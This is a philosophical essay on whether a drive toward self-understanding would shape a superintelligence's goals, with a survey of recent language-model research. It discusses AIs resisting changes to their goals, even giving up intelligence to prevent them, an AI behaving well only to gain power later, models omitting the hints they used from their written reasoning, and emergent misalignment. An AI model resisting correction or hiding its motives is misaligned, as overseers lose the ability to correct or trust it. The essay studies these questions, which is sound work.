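A programmer who plays chess badly can write a program that beats her. She knows the program's goal and expects it to win, but she can't predict its moves. If she could, she would be able to play as well as it does.

The program would have much the same difficulty if it could think about itself. It could know that it was trying to deliver checkmate, and that it would probably succeed, without knowing what it would play ten moves later. If each player has about 30 legal moves per turn, the next four turns alone can go 30⁴, or 810,000, different ways. Its later moves depend on which of these happens and on calculations it hasn't done yet.

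An agent can know what it will do without knowing the result, or the reverse. A man who buys a lottery ticket every Friday knows what he wants and what he will do on Friday, but not whether he will win. Someone who tosses a coin to choose between two buses that both go to her office knows where she will end up, but not which bus she will take.

A simple goal can therefore produce conduct that is hard to predict. The chess program's instructions fit in one sentence, and so do those of a program that always plays whichever legal move comes first in alphabetical order. Finding the first program's next move may take millions of calculations, while anyone who can read the board can predict the alphabetical program's move. The alphabetical program is easy to predict because it ignores what its moves lead to, and it usually loses for the same reason.

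A machine that wanted to foresee its own actions would have reason to prefer fixed routines to ambitious goals, even ones that are simple to describe. Turning the galaxy into paperclips would involve an enormous number of engineering problems whose solutions the machine couldn't know in advance. If it ran a lighthouse on a strict timetable, its actions would be much easier to foresee. If the machine only wanted to foresee what its goal would be, either goal would do. If it wanted to foresee its results, it would have reason to prefer goals it was almost certain to achieve, and for a very powerful machine these might include quite ambitious ones.

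Velleman's account doesn't require an agent to foresee its actions in much detail. The man who gets his coffee knows he is going to the kitchen, but he doesn't need to predict where each foot will land. The chess program could likewise predict that it will play the strongest move it can find. That prediction would be correct whichever move the program played, so it gives the program very little information about what it will do.

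A machine that designs a smarter successor faces the same difficulty. It can't foresee in detail what the successor will choose, at least where the successor's choices are better than its own. If it could work out those choices in time, it could make them itself and would already be as capable. It might trace the successor's program step by step, but it would usually finish long after the successor had acted. It could still know what goal it had given the successor, and expect the successor to be good at achieving it.

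That expectation would need support. The programmer can watch her program play thousands of games under fixed rules and count its wins, but a machine might have no comparable record for a successor that would do things nobody had tried.

If the machine thought of the successor as its own future self, building it would make the machine much less able to predict its own behavior. A machine with a maximized aim might therefore refuse to become more intelligent, unless it expected to become so much better at explaining its behavior that this outweighed the loss. A machine with a conditional aim would only need to understand why it was building the successor, and its present goals could explain that perfectly well.

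### Matching pennies

An agent may also have reason to be unpredictable. In the game of matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails and then reveal them together. If the coins match, the first player wins $1 from the second. Otherwise, the second wins $1 from the first.

Suppose a machine is the first player and shows heads 60 percent of the time. If its opponent knows this, she will always show tails. The machine then wins 40 percent of the rounds and loses 60 percent, so it loses an average of 20 cents a round. More generally, if it shows heads with probability p, an opponent who knows p can win an average of |2p − 1| dollars a round. This is zero only when p is one half, so the machine's best protection is to choose at random with equal odds.

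The opponent responds to the machine's self-prediction as Bob responds to an announcement, by choosing a move that makes the machine lose if it acts as predicted. If the machine keeps a description of its next move and she can read it, for example by inspecting the machine's memory or running a copy of the machine, she can win every round.

The machine loses because she can predict it, not because of its self-knowledge as such. If it has already chosen heads and can keep its choice secret, it loses nothing by knowing it. But if it can't be sure of its secrecy, it should leave the choice to a random device until the last moment, so that she has no choice to discover beforehand. Like the agent that rolls dice each morning, it could then foresee only the odds. That is no problem for a conditional aim, but a maximized aim might lead it to choose in advance and risk the money.

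In other games, an agent does better by being predictable. If both players win $1 when the coins match, the machine should announce heads and then show heads, and its partner should show heads too. Gilbert's warning about the closet door is a similar case, because the people in the building want Gilbert to be able to get out, and so does Gilbert.

An extreme case is a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka, which Hinchman discusses in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you very sick for a while but do no lasting harm. If you do form the intention, you get the money in the morning, whether or not you later drink. Since you know you will have no reason to drink once you have the money, you can't form the intention tonight, so you don't get paid.

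A machine with a strong enough disposition to do what it had predicted could collect the money. At midnight it could sincerely predict that it would drink, and at noon it would drink because it had predicted it. Gilbert couldn't do this, because its disposition only decides between motives that are already close in strength, and by noon it would have no other motive for drinking.

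## Stability: would the agent keep the goals it has?

A machine could also win the billionaire's million dollars by changing what it wants. If, before midnight, it made keeping its word a final goal, it would have a motive for drinking the toxin at noon. But agents usually have good reason not to change their final goals, and a drive toward self-understanding might give them another reason.

### Two reasons to keep a goal

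Suppose a paperclip maximizer could turn itself into a stamp collector. It expects to make a billion paperclips next year if it still wants paperclips, and none if it wants stamps. It judges the change by what it wants now, so it refuses. Bostrom calls this motive goal-content integrity. It applies only to final goals, so the machine should readily drop its plan for a wire factory if it finds a cheaper source of wire.

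Bostrom thinks the reason to preserve goals is in a sense more basic than self-preservation for software that can copy itself. If a thousand copies of the machine all have the goal of making paperclips, the loss of one copy hardly matters to the others.

The drive toward self-understanding would give the machine a different reason to keep its goal, though this is an inference from Velleman's account. After ten years of making paperclips, the machine knows how it behaves when wire runs short and can explain why it has forty half-built factories. If it suddenly wanted stamps, it would have to learn again how it behaves in many situations, and finishing the factories would no longer make sense. In *Self to Self*, Velleman describes identity crises in similar terms. When someone says he no longer knows who he is, his self-image has begun to fall apart because it is incoherent or doesn't fit his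 experience.

The two reasons can conflict. Suppose a rival offers to make two billion paperclips if the machine becomes a stamp collector. Goal-content integrity is no longer a reason to refuse, because accepting would produce more paperclips. The change would still make some of the machine's self-knowledge useless. If the machine has only a conditional aim, it has no objection to this, since it understands why it is changing. If it has a maximized aim, the later confusion is a reason to refuse, but a superintelligence might get over that confusion in seconds.

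A maximized aim also gives the machine a less obvious reason to keep its current goal. In the earlier example of a machine that helps with or refuses requests, switching from goal B to goal A seemed to save 180 bits, but that figure covered only future decisions. Suppose the machine has already made a million decisions by following goal B and wants to understand those too. It must keep the 200 bits that describe goal B, add 20 for goal A, and add about 20 more to record when it switched, so its self-description grows from 200 bits to 240. Switching shortens the description only if the machine stops trying to explain its past. The 40-bit increase is as trivial as the 180-bit saving, but it favors the goal the machine already has.

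### When an agent has reason to change

Bostrom gives several reasons besides saving storage why an agent might deliberately change its final goals. One is what he calls social signaling, as with the machine that makes keeping its word a final goal. Potential partners may refuse to deal with an agent they can't trust, so it may benefit from adopting such a goal and letting them verify that it has. An agent could also change its goals to satisfy or frustrate others' preferences about what it wants. It may even have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming someone motivated by compassion.

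In a footnote, Bostrom adds a stranger case, in which an agent believes that the universe contains many agents like itself and treats its own choices as evidence of theirs. It might adopt the goal of helping them, because that would be evidence that they had decided to help it. He notes that it could get the same result by acting each time as if it had that goal.

Most of these reasons depend on other agents, so they would matter less to a superintelligence with no rivals or partners. But even alone, a superintelligence could have a goal about its own goals. One that maximized its self-understanding would have such a goal, because it would want its goals to be easy to understand. Self-understanding could therefore change a machine's final goals for a reason already on Bostrom's list.

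People often let their goals change, and Bostrom suggests that this may be partly because they don't know exactly what their goals are. But they also make some of these changes knowingly. A man who doesn't particularly like children may decide to have one, foreseeing that he will come to value the child for its own sake. His decision can be intelligible to him, in Velleman's sense, because he can explain why he wants to be a father and predict what he will later care about. So the drive toward self-understanding gives an agent no reason to resist a change of goals that it understands in advance.

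### Conservatism against simplicity

Conservatism, Ngo's term for the wish to preserve one's existing values and goals, also limits how far an agent will simplify them. *Value systematization* suggests several sources for it in AI systems. Training changes a network in small steps and may have more trouble changing its earlier layers, so values stored there may be more likely to last. Developers might also build conservatism in, because a system whose core values often changed would be unreliable.

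Small changes to a network may still make a large difference to its goals. An AI might value honesty for its own sake and want influence only to promote honesty. If it instead came to value influence for its own sake and honesty only as a means to influence, it would still pursue both, but it would give up honesty whenever lying brought it more influence.

Ngo ends his second post on squiggle maximizers by generalizing the point that an AI's earlier values would make squiggles seem alien. He considers what might stop an AI's goals from becoming ever simpler. People could try better ways of inspecting and training AIs, but those who expect squiggle maximizers mostly doubt that this will work. AIs might also resist large changes to their goals, since such changes would harm the goals they already have. They might even give up some intelligence to prevent them. Ngo points out that this reason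 still applies however intelligent AIs become. He calls it an intuition, and thinks it counts mainly against squiggles and not against other goals that people would dislike.

Even a conservative agent's goals could change greatly through a long series of small revisions. If each of 100 revisions preserved 99 percent of what the previous version cared about, the last version might share only about 37 percent of the first one's values. An agent that compared each version only with the one before might accept every step. An agent protecting its present goals for Bostrom's reason would look ahead to the hundredth version and stop much earlier. Velleman's drive would do less to prevent the change, because each step could make sense to the version that took it.

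Value concretization, in which values become narrower, may not show in an agent's behavior. Ngo suggests that people may start out caring about friendship in general and gradually come to care mostly about particular friends. A woman whose values narrowed like this might still have dinner with the same three people every Friday. We would notice a difference only if they moved away and she didn't look for new friends. Either value explains her Friday dinners, so the drive toward self-understanding gives her little reason to prefer one over the other.

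Ngo thinks concretization could work in our favor. Suppose an AI behaves well only so that it can gain power later. Its desire for power rarely affects what it does, so training might remove that desire and leave an AI that simply values behaving well. A drive toward self-understanding might make this outcome less likely. If the AI constantly explained its good behavior to itself as a way of gaining power, it would keep using its desire for power, even if nobody else could tell.

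### The poor speller

In *Self to Self*, Velleman discusses the psychologist Prescott Lecky, who thought people's behavior is an effort to keep their view of themselves consistent. Lecky's example is an intelligent student who can't learn to spell despite years of extra lessons. The student once accepted the suggestion that he was a poor speller, and now he resists learning because spelling well wouldn't fit his idea of himself. Lecky thought the student misspells words for the same reason he refuses to steal. Velleman considers this an exaggeration, since many other things affect how people spell and whether they steal, but he would like to believe that the motive plays some part.

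If wanting to understand itself leads an agent to keep its goals, that desire can preserve a bad character as easily as a good one. The philosopher Clea Rees argues that people with certain vices would make no more sense to themselves if they reformed, and that someone may even make more sense by becoming more vicious. For example, a miser who is puzzled by nothing about himself except the large tips he occasionally leaves would be easier to understand if he stopped leaving them. Rees also questions Velleman's example of a lazy person whose life would be simpler without her laziness, because that person might also simplify her life by giving up the ambitions that her laziness frustrates.

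A self-conception can only go so far in keeping someone as he is. Velleman allows that a person who misjudges his own motives may try to act on a disposition he doesn't have, and fail. Someone who tells himself he is brave may steady his nerves, or he may run away. Rees goes further and argues that people can deliberately act in ways that fit neither their own idea of themselves nor anyone else's.

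Experiments on cognitive dissonance suggest another limit. In the best known of them, which Velleman describes in *Self to Self*, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people perform a tedious task and then tell the next participant that it was enjoyable. They paid some people $1 and others $20. Those who got $20 still thought the task was tedious, but those who got $1 came to believe that they had enjoyed it. Velleman favors the interpretation that $20 seemed to explain the lie and $1 did not, so the people who got $1 made sense of what they had said by coming to believe it.

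This interpretation assumes that the participants didn't know the real reason they had lied, which was pressure from the experimenter's authority. They also had to deceive themselves into believing that they had enjoyed the task all along. A superintelligence with good records of its own workings could find out why it had lied, and then explain the lie without changing its mind about the task.

Lecky's student might also escape if he saw that he misspells words partly because he thinks of himself as a poor speller. Like Gilbert, he could then describe himself differently and be right, as long as he acted accordingly. We should therefore expect a superintelligence to be less attached to a character that others had ascribed to it, though current AI models that take on characters people describe to them may be more like the student. A superintelligence could still have a bad character for other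 reasons, and understanding that character wouldn't by itself give it a motive to reform.

### A goal that came from an accident

Suppose developers train a machine to keep a warehouse tidy, but a faulty camera causes them to reward it for collecting red boxes. The machine ends up wanting red boxes for their own sake. Later, it learns about the faulty camera from its training records. It can now explain exactly why it wants red boxes, but it can't find a justification for wanting them.

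In his 2004 replies, Velleman distinguishes reasons that explain from reasons that justify. Parkinson's disease can explain why someone trembles without being a reason for him to tremble. Similarly, the faulty camera explains why the machine wants red boxes but does not justify wanting them.

This discovery would be a serious problem for a machine like Smith's ideal agent, who wants to be able to justify her desires. But a machine like Velleman's agent only needs to make sense of what it does, and it understands itself better after reading the records. When it moves a red box to a safer shelf, its desire for red boxes explains the move, and the faulty camera explains the desire.

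Velleman's remarks on laughter support this. Suppose you laugh at a joke at a party and realize that you are laughing partly because you are attracted to the woman who told it. Your laughter makes sense to you, so you can go ahead and laugh. But if you laugh because you are drunk, and you judge that the joke isn't funny, your laughter doesn't make sense to you. The machine's desire could similarly conflict with a judgment the machine already held. If it had always thought of itself as wanting only worthwhile things, it would have to reconsider either the boxes or its opinion of itself, and the drive doesn't determine which.

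In one debate about the orthogonality thesis, a participant argued that a superintelligence would examine the goal in its code, ask whether this was its true goal, and perhaps consult the people who wrote it. Others replied that it would do so only if it already cared about what those people had intended. One illustrated this with a story adapted from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which aliens prove that they designed human DNA. They explain that a typing error made us love our families when we were supposed to torture them, and they offer to rewire our brains.

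Few people would accept the offer. They would fully understand what caused their love and know that their designers considered it a mistake, but they would still love their families. The story makes it plausible that a machine could learn what its designers intended without coming to want it. It is less useful for deciding whether a goal can survive without any justification, because most people think their families deserve to be loved whatever the aliens intended, while the machine may have no comparable justification for valuing red boxes.

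### Does the aim validate itself?

An agent can also ask what justifies its aim of understanding itself. Velleman argues that nobody can reflect on this aim without already using it. He says this makes the aim unlike a cat allergy, which a person can deplore even though the reaction comes from a working immune system. But he concedes that an agent who can't withdraw from the aim doesn't have to approve of it.

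Velleman thinks people come to approve of their desire to understand themselves because approving of it helps them do so. Someone who consciously accepts a norm can use it to describe and predict a large part of what she does. If she accepts the norm of doing what makes sense, she can describe herself in general terms as someone who does what makes sense, and she has a further incentive to live up to that description. Her desire to understand herself has thus led her to endorse that desire, in a process that Velleman says "affirms itself."

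A 2017 paper in *Philosophical Studies* argued that the process can also lead an agent to reject the standard it relies on. The consequentialist in Velleman's own example disregards any reason that isn't about results. If he deliberates exactly as Velleman describes, he should conclude that the fact that he would understand an action is no reason to perform it, because that fact isn't about results. He may still value self-understanding when it helps him do good, but he will think it arbitrary to make self-understanding the standard for what he has reason to do.

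This differs from a better-known objection by the philosopher David Enoch. He imagines a "shmagent," a creature much like an agent but without the constitutive aim, and asks why we should be agents rather than shmagents. The standard reply is that the shmagent defeats itself, because anyone who asks for a reason is already deliberating as an agent. The philosopher Leffler argues that new versions of the objection pose a significant problem for theories like Velleman's. Whether or not the standard reply succeeds, it doesn't help with the consequentialist, because he is already an agent and is deliberating correctly.

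The consequentialist might even have to doubt his consequentialism, if he knows that the aim of self-understanding has shaped all his deliberation and he considers that aim unjustified. The critic leaves this open because it depends on what it would make sense for someone with the consequentialist's character to conclude, and there may be no clear answer.

A person who finds this drive arbitrary can do little about it, but a machine might be able to delete it. Suppose a paperclip maximizer loses one paperclip in a thousand because it avoids conduct it can't understand. If it makes a billion a year, it loses a million. Goal-content integrity protects its desire for paperclips but not the drive, which isn't one of its final goals. If the drive is only a conditional aim, it wouldn't rule out the deletion either, because deleting it to make more paperclips makes perfect sense for a machine that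 wants paperclips. A machine with a maximized aim would have a reason to refuse, since being intelligible would be one of its final goals.

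## Evidence from current AI systems

Nobody has built a superintelligence, and nobody is known to have given a machine Velleman's drive. But experiments on language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, bear on some of the same questions. Researchers have tested whether models have consistent preferences, whether they can predict their own behavior, whether training favors broad dispositions over narrow ones, and whether models take on characters that people ascribe to AI.

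### Choosing between outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes at a time, drawn from a list of 500. The outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to answer with a single letter. The researchers repeated the questions with the options in both orders and recorded how often a model chose each outcome.

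The researchers then looked for circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, which money pumps exploit. A model that chose at random would have circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The rate fell sharply as models got larger and was below 1 percent in the largest.

The researchers also tested whether a single ranking could account for a model's choices. They gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for some wavering. The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

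P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If the parrot has an average utility of 3, a free lunch has 2, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot about 84 percent of the time. The formula fitted the choices of more capable models better. These models also came closer to valuing gambles as expected utility theory requires.

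Most of this evidence concerns what models say they prefer. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility a little over 60 percent of the time. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) studied choices between real-world tasks and again found that more capable models were more coherent. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found that a single ranking predicted about 94 percent of the choices of seven newer models, but also reported a gap between these rankings and the models' behavior. A model might therefore rank an outcome highly without doing much to bring it about. Such a ranking would have less influence on behavior than the grief in Velleman's example of a good cry, which produces tears whether or not anyone asks about it.

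Each model may also have more than one ranking. Suppose a model chooses A over B 80 percent of the time, and B over C 70 percent of the time. If it has a single ranking and its choices vary only because of random noise, it should choose A over C at least 80 percent of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found significant violations of this rule in every model it tested. A model that chose A over C only 60 percent of the time would break the rule without having circular preferences, so this finding is compatible with the low rate of circular preferences that Mazeika and colleagues found. The models may have different rankings for different occasions, like the woman who is strict with her staff and gentle with her children.

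Even a perfect fit would show only that a model's preferences are consistent. The utilities could still be as unrelated to one another as the entries in the earlier table of a million outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues did find some order among them: for many goods, the utility of having N units rises with the logarithm of N, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. But the same analysis implied that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The model's answer to a direct question may contradict such a preference, so its preferences can be coherent without matching its description of itself.

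One of their results also bears on stability. The researchers had models rate descriptions of futures in which a model's preferences had reversed. Larger models rated these futures lower, especially when the reversal was severe, as we would expect from goal-content integrity. But the models were only rating descriptions, and the researchers don't claim that current models resist having their values changed.

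### Errors on long tasks

A study published a year later seems to point the other way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, wanted to know whether capable models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They usually gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. The researchers call variance's share of the total error (squared bias plus variance) "error-incoherence." If a model has a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 1, its error-incoherence is 10 percent. If better training reduces the squared bias to 1 and leaves the variance unchanged, its error-incoherence rises to 50 percent, even though its errors are much smaller and its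 answers scatter no more than before.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. This pattern also appeared when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same task, so it isn't only because harder tasks take longer.

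Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and somewhat less coherent on the hardest, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

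Averaging several answers reduced the variance, as statistical theory predicts. An AI acting in the world often can't do this, because it can't undo its first attempt. The researchers also suggest that it takes considerable effort to make any complicated system behave as if it were optimizing one fixed objective. They did not test this explanation, and companies have since released more capable models than the ones they studied.

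The two studies don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. Mazeika and colleagues asked models for one-letter judgments about outcomes and combined the repeated answers before checking for circular preferences. This removes much of the variation that Hägele and colleagues set out to measure. They tested how reliably a model reaches a target that the researchers chose, and a model could do this badly even if its own preferences were perfectly consistent.

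Error-incoherence is therefore closer to a lack of self-predictability than to any of the three kinds of incoherence above. A model whose long attempts at a task end differently each time could know exactly what it was trying to do but predict only the odds of each result. If this pattern persisted in much more capable systems, a machine with a maximized aim would have reason to avoid long and difficult tasks.

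### Self-prediction and introspection

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict their own behavior, such as whether they would continue a series with an even number. At first, the models were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on 30,000 examples of their own behavior. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 percent to 49.4 percent on sets of questions it hadn't trained on.

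The researchers also had models predict each other's behavior. Llama 70B's predictions of its own behavior were about 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o's predictions of Llama, although GPT-4o is generally the stronger model and had trained on the same facts about Llama. They concluded that Llama had access to information about itself that wasn't in those facts. It may have worked out its answer internally and then checked whether the number was even, much as a machine could predict its bridge design by running the same calculation early. The models failed on harder tasks, such as predicting features of a story they would write.

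Other tests found no such access. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) compared models' judgments about sentences with the probabilities they assign to those sentences, and found that a model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models'. The paper also points out that Binder's result is hard to interpret because the models compared differ so much. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), models did no better than chance at judging whether they had written a text at a high or low "temperature," a setting that controls how random their word choices are.

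Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tried a more direct method. He recorded the activations that a concept, such as text in capital letters, produces in a model, and later added them to the model's activations while it answered a question about its own thoughts. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the added concept about 20 percent of the time.

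In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a model's answer where it made no sense, and the model afterward described the word as an accident. But when he also added the concept of bread to the model's earlier activations, the model described the word as intentional. This resembles Velleman's distinction between a person's actions and things that merely happen in her, since the model seems to check its output against its earlier intentions. Lindsey stresses that these abilities are highly unreliable and that models may invent much of what they say about their experiences.

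In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) suspect that models detect only that something is unusual. They added a condition in which they pushed a model toward a concept through the wording of the prompt, without directly altering its activations. Four openly available models often reported tampering, even when the instructions told them to distinguish it from the influence of the prompt. They couldn't repeat the test on Lindsey's model because outsiders have no access to it.

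In the largest of these studies, *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how 12 models behaved in nine evaluations, counting versions with and without reasoning separately. The evaluations covered behaviors such as giving up a correct answer under pressure, misusing tools and lying. The researchers then asked each model how often it would behave in these ways in various situations. In the table, a correlation of 1 means that the predictions rose and fell exactly in line with the behavior, and 0 means that they were no help in predicting it.

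| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model's report about itself, given only a description | 0.04 |
| Its prediction after seeing its own record in other situations | 0.19 |
| A separate model's prediction from the same record | 0.28 |
| Its prediction after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its prediction for "capable AI agents in general," from the same questions | 0.28 |
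| Other models' predictions about themselves, from the same questions | 0.35 |
| How other models actually behaved | 0.53 |

The models therefore knew something about how AI assistants behave, but almost nothing about how they differed from other assistants. On some tests, models behave so similarly that there is little individual character to know, but the models also did poorly on tests where they differ a great deal. They also gave more flattering answers about themselves than about AI agents in general, admitting to less of the harmful behavior. The most capable models did not predict themselves detectably better than the smaller ones, although the data can't rule out a small improvement.

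These results are compatible with those of Binder and colleagues, who asked about single answers, which a model can work out the same way it would when actually answering. Blandfort and Pawar asked how often a model would do something across many situations, and they suggest that no single calculation inside the model contains that figure. Similarly, you may know how you would answer one question without knowing how often you interrupt people.

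Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behavior. The models learned to predict some of it, but the training also changed how they behaved, so the predictions partly described their behavior before the training. An agent like Gilbert would have brought its behavior back into line with its description, but there was no sign that these models did.

However, these experiments don't test the kind of self-prediction that matters most to Velleman. Researchers ask for a prediction in one conversation and measure the behavior in another, so the prediction can't influence the behavior. The man who wants coffee may know he is going to the kitchen and still be quite wrong about how many cups he drinks in a week. Likewise, a model could predict its general tendencies poorly and still be good at doing what it has just said it will do.

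Intelligibility also requires an agent to explain its behavior, and the evidence on this is less encouraging. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in a question. Models used the hints but usually didn't mention them in their written reasoning, so their explanations of how they reached the answer were often incomplete, like those of the people in Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment.

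### Narrow training and broad misbehavior

Training might favor simple dispositions even in a model that knows little about itself, as Ngo suggests in his account of value systematization. Researchers have looked for such a preference in a phenomenon called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it began giving harmful answers to unrelated remarks such as "I am bored." *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) later tested three models fine-tuned on narrow sets of medical, financial or sports examples. On 168 prompts from outside these fields, the models gave misaligned answers 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 percent of the time.

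A possible explanation is that "give bad advice" is a simpler rule than "give bad advice about money." *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) treats training as a search for the minimum description length, and shows that the patterns a network learns depend on how much data it has, as in the earlier example of the machine that answers requests. But if every training example is bad advice about money, both rules predict the examples equally well, so adding "about money" only makes the rule longer, however many examples there are.

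*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared the broad and narrow solutions using measures of efficiency and stability, and found that general misalignment is much easier for a model to reach than narrow misalignment. "Stability" here is a property of what the network has learned, and doesn't mean that an agent wants to keep its goals.

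Zhang and colleagues then tried to find a narrower solution themselves. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on risky financial advice many times, varying how the size of the training steps changed over time. No run learned the financial examples at least as well as another while behaving clearly better on other subjects. This is weak evidence that narrow solutions are hard to reach, because all the runs may have reached similar solutions. The researchers added nothing to the training to reward a model for confining its bad advice to money.

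The misbehavior is also less uniform than it would be if the model followed a simple rule. In one example, a fine-tuned model's scores for harmlessness ranged from 73 to 99 depending on the question. Zhang and colleagues could partly predict these differences from the activations the questions produced before fine-tuning. So the model may have learned to respond differently to the training questions, with the change spreading most to questions it represents similarly, rather than adopting a general policy of giving bad advice.

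Other researchers doubt how robust the phenomenon is. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, but this effect depended largely on the length of the answers in the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that measured rates of misalignment change substantially when researchers grade the same answers with different judges or thresholds, and that the usual tests don't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. It also says that why narrow training spreads so widely is still an open question.

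Even if simplicity is the right explanation, it applies to a choice between rules that fit the training examples equally well. But an agent trying to understand itself can distinguish such rules by examining its own conduct. If it gave bad advice about money and good advice about everything else, its record would show this, and "I give bad advice" would be a poor description of it.

### Learning a character from descriptions of AI

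Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether training on text about AI can give a model a character, much as a suggestion did for Lecky's poor speller. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on mostly the same web text. They left the text unchanged for one model and removed most discussion of AI for another. For the other two, they added millions of invented documents, about 1 percent of the total, which described AIs in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

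They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of situations with two possible actions. In one, the model had to design its successor and could make it loyal to the developers' specification or, secretly, to the model's own values. The invented documents covered situations like those in the questions drawn from articles, but the researchers wrote none for the questions drawn from textbooks.

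| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions from articles | Misaligned choices, questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples thus had a much larger effect than bad ones, and the effect extended to situations that the documents hadn't covered. It also lasted through the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. After that training, when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs also ended up better aligned than the ordinary one, which we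 wouldn't expect if models simply learned to behave like the AIs described in their training data.

These are small models, and they chose between two written options without having to act on either. The researchers could afford to train each version only once. The added documents also explained why the AIs in them had rejected the alternative, so the models may have learned both a character to imitate and arguments for behaving well.

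Tice and colleagues call their result "self-fulfilling," and it resembles what Velleman says about people's self-images, but a language model could produce it without any wish to be consistent with a picture of itself. Before its further training, a language model predicts text. If someone tells it that the speaker is an AI assistant, it can use what its training text said about AI assistants to predict what this one would choose, as it would for a pirate or a nun.

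This fits with Blandfort and Pawar's suggestion that models' descriptions of themselves come from text about AI assistants in general. If the same text also shapes how a model behaves, its self-description and behavior could partly agree without either causing the other. The two also agree rather poorly, so any influence of self-description on behavior can't be very strong in these models.

### Abilities, biases and motives

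A model that could predict itself perfectly might still have no drive to do so. Binder and colleagues improved models' self-predictions by training them on the right answers, which could make a model more accurate without giving it a drive to predict itself. An agent with Velleman's drive to understand itself would also be averse to conduct it couldn't explain, and would be more likely to do something because it had said it would.

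Researchers could test for the second of these tendencies by offering a model two tasks that it chooses about equally often, having it announce one picked at random, and seeing whether the announcement makes it more likely to do that task. Without the random choice, the announcement might only reveal a preference the model already had. But a positive result would still be ambiguous. Language models learn from text in which people often do what they have just said they would do, so a model might follow through simply by imitating them. A model that avoided acts it couldn't explain, even when this hindered its other goals, would be better evidence of a drive, provided nothing in its training had taught it to do so.

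Training can also favor simplicity without giving the model a motive to seek it. Breeders select dachshunds for short legs, but that doesn't make the dogs want short legs. Likewise, if training favors a broad disposition because it is simpler, the resulting model has that disposition, but it need not prefer simplicity or try to simplify its goals further.

Training could still affect what a drive toward self-understanding would do, because the drive needs other motives to act on. Suppose developers wanted a machine to win at chess, but training made it want to win at everything. If the machine also had Velleman's drive and understood itself correctly, the drive would reinforce the broader goal.

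## Whether the pressure favors human-friendly or alien goals

The drive toward self-understanding mostly reinforces the motives a machine already has, so its effect on people depends largely on what those motives are. But a machine that preferred simple, coherent, stable or predictable goals might drop some of its goals, and the ones it kept might be better or worse for us.

Call a goal human-friendly if people would fare well under a powerful machine that pursued it, and alien if a machine with that goal would care no more about people than about gravel. A pressure on goals is neutral selection if it leaves the odds between human-friendly and alien goals unchanged. We can calculate its effect as follows:

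odds afterward = odds beforehand × (share of friendly goals that survive ÷ share of alien goals that survive)

Even a very strong pressure can be neutral between friendly and alien goals if it removes the same share of each. In a group of 1,000 machines, 10 with friendly goals and 990 with alien ones, the odds of a friendly goal are 1 to 99. If the pressure removes 90 percent of each kind, 1 friendly machine and 99 alien ones remain, so the odds don't change. If it removes 90 percent of the friendly machines but only half of the alien ones, the odds fall to 1 to 495.

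### Are human values too complicated?

Yudkowsky's best-known reason for expecting that a superintelligence's goals would tend to be alien is that human values are complex. He claims that if we told a powerful AI in a few lines what the world should be like, the result would be a disaster. The philosopher William Frankena listed things that people value for their own sake, including health, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, peace and adventure. We can't derive most of these from the others, so a full description of what we want would have to be long.

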